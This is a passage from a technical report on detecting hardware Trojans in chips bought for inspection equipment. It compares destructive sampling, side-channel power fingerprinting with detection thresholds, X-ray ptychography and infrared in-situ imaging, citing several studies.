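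The old computer was fast enough for the job. The prototype recorded 262,144 gamma rays, sorted them into 12 energy bands and compared the totals with those from a reference object. This would take two or three minutes at the count rate expected in an inspection. In the test, the reference was a cobalt source, and the false object was the same source with a little radioactive caesium added. The team measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate.

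The 6502 is also unusually easy to inspect. Its features are several micrometres across, large enough to see with visible light, and enthusiasts have worked out its entire circuit from photographs. A buyer who destroyed a few could compare every transistor with a published diagram. For added or rewired transistors, *d* should be close to 1.

But the argument from age applies only to the old parts. Kütt and Glaser's prototype also needed two custom-built cards, one to power the radiation detector and the other to turn its signals into numbers. These contained newer components, including a converter chip that every measurement passed through before reaching the processor. A Trojan in that chip could falsify the data even if the 6502 worked correctly. Kütt and Glaser suggested replacing the power module with simple separate parts, and the converter would need similar attention.

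The buyer also has to know that the processor is old. A manufacturer still produces the 6502, and a counterfeiter can print a false date on a new chip. Kütt and Glaser left this problem for future work, but suggested comparing the chip with the known design by high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or finding a direct way to confirm its age or origin. Until someone develops such a check, an inspector who receives an apparently vintage processor from the host still has to rely on sampling and custody.

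## Testing the chips that are kept

To learn about the other 950 chips directly, the buyer needs a test that leaves them usable. Such tests show much less than an SEM does, but the buyer can run them on all 950 chips and use the destroyed sample to learn what a genuine chip's result looks like.

### Fingerprinting the sample before destroying it

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, proposed the main way of linking the two. It relies on side channels, measurable by-products of a chip's operation such as power use, temperature and radio emission. The buyer proceeds in four steps:

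1. Run a set of inputs on a few chips from the lot and record their side channels.
2. Work out from these records how much the chips vary. This gives the fingerprint.
3. Destroy the same few chips and compare them with the design, to confirm that they were authentic.
4. Run the same inputs on every remaining chip and set aside any whose record doesn't fit the fingerprint.

A power test may let the buyer detect a Trojan without triggering it, but ordinary differences between genuine chips can hide it. *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, explains how Agrawal's team separated two kinds of noise. Measurement noise changes with each measurement, so averaging many runs removes most of it. Process noise comes from small manufacturing differences, such as slightly thicker wires or leakier transistors. It is the same in every run on a given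 chip, so averaging doesn't reduce it.

The team dealt with process noise by analyzing the whole power recording instead of its total. A leaky chip tends to draw more current throughout, so process noise raises or lowers many points of the recording together. The method finds patterns of variation that hardly ever occur among genuine chips and checks each new chip for them. This can reveal a small extra current even if it would be lost in the total.

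The original tests simulated two encryption circuits with process variation of ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%. A counter or a particular value triggered the Trojans, which took up between 0.01% and 10% of the circuit. The method could detect some that were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit.

That was a striking result in 2007, but the detection limit is relative to the size of the circuit. On a chip with 100 million transistors, 0.01% is 10,000 transistors, enough for an elaborate Trojan. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding smaller Trojans in chips of that size would require engineers to design chips differently.

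### Where to set the threshold

The buyer can measure one quantity on every chip, such as the current it draws while idle. In *DISTROY*, Gwon, Kung and Vlah describe the readings as two overlapping curves, one for sound chips, spread out by process variation, and one for altered chips, shifted towards higher readings by the Trojan's current. The buyer picks a threshold and flags every chip above it. A sound chip above the threshold is a false alarm, and an altered chip below it is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses.

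If the measurements follow a bell curve, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations above the average flags 1% of sound chips. The share of altered chips it flags then depends only on how many standard deviations the Trojan shifts the measurement.

| Trojan's effect, in standard deviations | Altered chips flagged |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 3.6 | 90% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.6% |

A screen can catch 90% of altered chips with 1% false alarms only if the Trojan shifts the measurement by at least 3.6 standard deviations. If idle current varies between chips with a standard deviation of 5%, the Trojan would have to add 18% to the current. A Trojan that added half as much, 9%, would be caught only about 30% of the time. To catch one that adds 0.01%, the buyer would have to reduce the standard deviation to less than 0.003%, which is why most research in this field is about removing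 process noise.

The threshold is an estimate, because measuring 50 chips gives the standard deviation only to within about 10%. A threshold meant to flag 1% of sound chips might flag anything from 0.5% to 1.8%, which is between five and 17 false alarms among 950 chips. The 50 should also come from every wafer and packaging batch, because a fingerprint taken from one wafer could wrongly flag sound chips from another.

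### Adding a screen to the sample

In the running example, the buyer now records the side channels of 50 of the 1,000 chips, then destroys them and finds nothing wrong. The buyer then puts the other 950 through a screen assumed to flag 90% of altered chips and 1% of sound ones.

If one chip in the lot is altered, it stays out of the sample with probability 0.95 and gets past the screen with probability 0.10. It goes into service with probability

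0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095

or just under one in ten. The screen also flags about ten sound chips (950 × 0.01 = 9.5), and the buyer can destroy and inspect those next. The total cost is about 60 chips. To reach the same result by sampling alone, the buyer would have to destroy 905.

Destroying the flagged chips takes an altered one out of use even if the microscope misses the alteration.

The screen accounts for nearly all of the chance of catching the altered chip. Without the screen, the chip would go undetected 95% of the time, compared with 10% without the random sample.

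| Altered chips the screen flags | Lone altered chip escapes, 50 destroyed | Lone altered chip escapes, 100 destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 45% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 9% |
| 99% | 0.95% | 0.9% |

Once there is a decent screen, doubling the random sample barely lowers the chance of escape. It's much better to lower the screen's threshold and accept more false alarms. If the screen flags 5% of sound chips, it catches 97.5% of altered ones, and the chance of escape falls from 9.5% to 2.4%. The buyer has to destroy about 38 more chips to do this. Destroying 38 more at random would lower the chance only to 9.1%.

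The 90% detection rate is also the weakest assumption in the calculation. The buyer can count the chips in the sample and can check the false-alarm rate by destroying the chips the screen flags. But the buyer can't learn from the lot what share of altered chips the screen would catch, because that depends on a Trojan the buyer has never seen. If the true rate is 20%, the altered chip escapes 76% of the time, and the screening results look the same as they would at 90%.

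### Measurements on real chips

The University of New Mexico slides describe one of the more convincing tests on manufactured silicon. In 2010, Aarestad, Acharyya and colleagues used 45 chips that IBM had made in a 65 nm process. Each chip contained a grid of 4,000 cells that could imitate a Trojan by drawing a little extra current. The team measured the steady current at four supply points at once, first with every imitation Trojan off, then with each of nine switched on in turn at ten strengths, from 8 to 62 microamps. This gave 45 clean sets of measurements and 4,050 altered ones.

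A leaky chip draws more current through all four supply points, while a Trojan draws most of its current through the points nearest to it. The team therefore plotted the currents in pairs, fitted a line through the clean chips and set limits three standard deviations on either side of it. They counted a chip as altered if it fell outside the limits in any of the six plots. If the variation is bell-shaped, this rule should flag at most about 1.6% of clean chips, close to the rate in the running example.

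At first, differences in the resistance of the supply wiring hid many of the weaker Trojans. The team corrected for these differences using calibration circuits it had built under each supply point, and then detected more of the Trojans. A buyer whose chips lack such circuits can't make the same correction. According to UNM, the path-delay fingerprinting method that Jin and Makris proposed in 2008 also relied on destroying a sample of chips after measuring them, but they tested it on simulated chips.

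Another way to cancel process noise is to compare parts of the same chip. In *Self-Referencing*, Du, Narasimhan and colleagues give the example of a small arithmetic circuit with an adder and a subtractor. If the chip has fast transistors, both draw more current, but a Trojan in the subtractor raises only the subtractor's current. The team activated one region at a time and compared each with all the others. In simulations and tests on a programmable chip, they reported finding Trojans that took up less than 0.01% of the area, even when process variation shifted the transistors' switching voltage by up to 20%. The comparison also indicates which region to examine under the microscope.

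Lecomte, Fournier and Maurine (2017), in *An On-Chip Technique to Detect Hardware Trojans and Assist Counterfeit Identification*, measured how small a Trojan's signal can be. They built 60 ring oscillators on each of 24 boards carrying FPGAs, the programmable chips that TRUST also covered. A ring oscillator is a loop of gates that switches back and forth at a speed that depends on the local supply voltage. One cycle took about 6,700 picoseconds. Adding a circuit to imitate a Trojan lengthened the cycle by 150 picoseconds at the nearest oscillator and about 20 elsewhere. Running that circuit added only another five to nine picoseconds. The same oscillator's cycle could differ by more than 500 picoseconds between two unaltered boards.

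So the largest effect was less than a third of the difference between two genuine chips. Lecomte and colleagues handled this by testing whether a whole lot was altered, because they considered it unrealistic that an attacker would alter a single device. Averaging over many chips reduces process noise while preserving the effect of a Trojan they share, but it doesn't help a buyer find one altered chip. Gwon and colleagues propose a similar rule, which raises an alarm only if at least two chips in a group exceed the threshold. In their simulations, using groups of six or more eliminated misses of a one-gate Trojan in a 100-gate circuit. If only one chip in the lot were altered, the rule would raise an alarm only if a genuine chip also exceeded the threshold.

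Programmable chips also make these experiments easier than a real inspection. A buyer has to compare different chips, but researchers can load the clean design and then the altered one into the same chip, so the process noise is identical in both. *ChipletQuake* (2025) did this with an encryption circuit and a version that leaks its key, using 500 recordings for each set. Lecomte and colleagues note that an earlier ring-oscillator method worked on FPGAs but gave only partly similar results on a custom chip, possibly because the chip's built-in counter was less precise.

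### Altered references and well-chosen Trojans

If the attacker altered the masks, all 50 reference chips contain the Trojan, and the fingerprint built from them includes its effects. The other 950 chips then match the fingerprint and pass. Only microscope inspection can prevent this mistake, and it would fail if it systematically missed the alteration, for example a swap between look-alike cells. The destroyed sample therefore protects the screen against an alteration that all or most of the chips share, though it contributes little against a single altered chip.

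A reference set that is only partly altered also weakens the screen. Suppose 10% of the lot is altered, five of the 50 reference chips carry the Trojan, and the microscope misses all five. Their readings raise the average and widen the apparent spread of genuine chips. If the buyer sets the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above that average, the screen catches only about 43% of altered chips, compared with 90% with only genuine chips in the reference set.

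Some methods try to work without a reference. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (Tahghigh and Salmani, 2026) looks for distinct groups in a chip's own radio emissions. On encryption circuits with four different Trojans, recordings made while the Trojan was active separated clearly from the rest. But a Trojan that stays dormant throughout the test produces no second group.

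Small Trojans can escape detection even when testers have a perfect reference. Andrew Huang, who designs electronics that owners can inspect, gives an example in *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, 2026). An attacker could add a few kilobytes of hidden memory to a small modern chip, and the effect on power use would be indistinguishable from normal manufacturing differences. Two kilobytes of ordinary static memory contain about 100,000 transistors, so a Trojan this small is still large enough for a useful attack.

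Published detection rates also tend to be too high, because researchers usually place their test Trojans at random. In *ATTRITION*, Gohil, Guo and colleagues (2022) used machine learning to choose the Trojans, and their attacks on leading side-channel methods succeeded on average 211 times as often as randomly placed ones. A rate of 90% measured on random Trojans therefore shouldn't go into the two-stage calculation if the buyer fears a competent attacker. The two-cell swaps that the microscope can miss are likely to be hard to detect with side-channel methods too, since they add no gates and should change the chip's current very little.

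### The 2026 Cornell study of microcontrollers

A team at Cornell University tested a cheap screen of this kind in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*. Inspectors would screen every incoming part and send the suspicious ones for destructive analysis, much as in the two-stage example. The team recorded the power use of a microcontroller, a small all-in-one processor, while it encrypted data. They trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of the genuine program and used another 400 to set the threshold.

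All the tampering was in the firmware, the program stored on the chip, and none of it changed the silicon. The team made four changes, first all together in one program and then one at a time.

| Change to the program | Flagged at 1% false alarms | Flagged at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| All four together | 93.2% | 97.1% |
| Extra computation when the first input byte has a certain value | 100% | 100% |
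| Delay after each encryption | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One wrong bit in each encrypted output | 52.6% | 70.1% |
| Hidden command that returns a stored secret | 0% | 0% |

The screen missed the hidden command because the test never used it. Code that isn't running draws no current of its own, so a power test can cover only the parts of a program that run. The wrong bit is less worrying than you would think from its score, because anyone who compared the output with a known correct answer would notice the error.

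The 93.2% measures something different from the 90% in the running example. It is the share of recordings flagged, not the share of chips, because every recording came from a single microcontroller in a single session. The test therefore did not include chip-to-chip variation, the main obstacle to fingerprinting. The team acknowledges that it needs to repeat the work on more devices and in more sessions.

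Two results also suggest that something other than the tampering affected the scores. The program with all four changes included the delay, yet the screen flagged it less often than the program with the delay alone. The team describes the result for the hidden command as chance level, but reports a score of zero on a standard measure of how well a test ranks altered recordings above genuine ones, where chance would give 0.5. Taken literally, zero means that every recording of the tampered program looked more normal than every genuine one, so the test separated them consistently but in the wrong direction. Drift between recordings might explain both results, and it could have inflated the good scores too.

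Power screening can be quick, since recording 2,000 traces in the study took minutes. The study gives no detection rate for altered silicon. A buyer would also need a new model for each type of chip, and for any change to the program, clock or voltage that noticeably affects power use.

### X-ray ptychography

Imaging the kept chips would give more direct evidence than measuring their current. X-ray ptychography is the sharpest method that doesn't require delayering. A narrow X-ray beam moves across the chip in overlapping steps, a detector records how the X-rays scatter at each step, and a computer works out the structure that would produce those patterns. Repeating the scan from many angles gives a three-dimensional image of the transistors and all the wiring.

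According to *An Ultra-Compact X-Ray Free-Electron Laser* (2020), researchers have imaged chips this way at a resolution of 14.6 nm. *Accelerated deep self-supervised ptycho-laminography for three-dimensional nanoscale imaging of integrated circuits* (2023) cites a scan at 18.9 nm of a chip made in a 16 nm process. That scan used laminography, which tilts the chip's axis of rotation. Conventional tomography would turn a flat chip edge-on, and the beam would then have to pass through millimetres of silicon. It therefore works better on a small piece cut from the chip, but cutting would destroy a chip that is meant to be kept.

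Resolution of this kind should be enough to show the vias and wires of a 28 nm chip, including rewiring that a one-layer SEM inspection would miss, but scanning a large area takes too long. bunniestudios' *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, a 2024 post by Huang, reports about three hours for 20 cubic microns. Even if this means a cube 20 µm on each side, and one cube is deep enough to include every layer, a square millimetre would take 2,500 cubes and 7,500 hours, or more than ten months. The machine-learning method in the 2023 paper made the process up to 9.57 times faster, which would cut the time for a square millimetre to about a month, still far too slow for 950 chips. It makes more sense to scan a small region that another test has marked as suspicious.

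X-rays can also harm the chip. They knock electrons loose, leaving some charge trapped in the transistors' insulating layers, which can make the transistors leak current or switch at the wrong voltage. A sharper image generally needs a larger dose. Before using a scanned chip in a weapon, the buyer would have to scan some spares at the same dose and test whether they still worked and how well they aged.

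The X-ray source is a synchrotron the size of a building, and few exist. Huang (2023) points out in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* that the chip has to travel there and back, which gives someone a chance to swap it after the scan unless the owner carries it by hand. Huang also believes ptychography can't show changes in doping.

Laboratory X-ray machines avoid the journey but show less detail. *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026) reports that commercial machines typically resolve 300 nm to 1 µm, and it describes an experimental machine that can image 160 nm features. At that resolution a buyer could check the thicker upper wiring but not the transistors or the vias inside a modern standard cell. The paper also reports that foundries investigating a fault want an answer in about a day. One scan had taken about 240 hours before a new detector shortened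 it.

### Infrared inspection in place

Huang's own method, Infra-Red, In-Situ inspection, gives up detail for speed and convenience. With its infrared filter removed, an ordinary camera sensor responds weakly to the infrared light that passes through silicon. Huang shines this light through the back of the chip and photographs what the lowest metal layer reflects. The image is about 100 times dimmer than one in visible light, but a brighter lamp and an exposure of several seconds can compensate.

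The wavelength limits the detail to about a micron. The camera can show blocks of memory, input and output circuits, and differences in texture between areas of logic, but not individual gates, because a typical cell on a 28 nm chip is only 0.8 µm high. By 2024, Huang had an automated machine that could image a whole chip in minutes. At three minutes each, 950 chips would take about two days.

According to bunniestudios, the images give a reasonable chance of counting every gate on a 130 nm chip. On a 22 nm chip, they can set an upper limit on hidden logic of a couple of dozen flip-flops, small circuits that each store one bit. A Trojan with more than a thousand extra gates would probably stand out if the gates were close together. The method reveals little about the upper wiring and nothing about doping. These limits are engineering estimates, and a blind test like the one on SEM inspection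 would give them a firmer basis.

Huang suggests combining infrared images with a scan chain, a test circuit that links a chip's flip-flops so that a tester can load values and read back the results. This checks the connections that infrared can't show. A Trojan could detect the test and return the results of an unmodified chip, but if the test is complicated enough, the extra gates needed would take up enough space to show in infrared. The scheme depends on the manufacturer sharing its test data and leaving the scan chain accessible.

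According to Huang's 2024 slides for 38C3, a hacker conference, the method works on chips with an exposed silicon back, preferably polished, and on silicon with light background doping. It doesn't work through plastic, so a buyer who wants to use it has to specify the package before ordering.

The Baochip-1x, a 22 nm processor now on sale with much of its design published, has a polished back for infrared inspection, according to Crowd Supply. Open Source For You described it as the first production-qualified chip engineered for non-destructive verification. Images of the chip published in April 2026 were taken with an expensive laser microscope, which gives more contrast than a home-made camera. In the next post, bunniestudios used them to check the chip's memory.

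An added block of memory would be obvious even with a basic camera, because the smallest block is far larger than a pixel. Extra columns in an existing block would also show, since each needs visible supporting circuits. Rows are too fine to count. If someone at the foundry customised the block to squeeze in one more row, Huang rates the chance of seeing it at 22 nm as "a coin toss", though in the same passage he calls it probably detectable. The inspection would reduce the possible hiding place from several kilobytes to a few dozen bytes, which is still enough for a copy of an encryption key.

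Infrared inspection therefore covers the hidden memory that power measurements could miss. The buyer could also fingerprint the lot in infrared by photographing all 1,000 chips before destroying the 50, then comparing the other 950 with the ones that passed under the SEM. Because the camera needs only the exposed back of the chip, the buyer can photograph each one again after assembly, when custody is hardest to maintain. These later photographs would reveal a substitute with a different arrangement of blocks, but not a close copy with two swapped cells.
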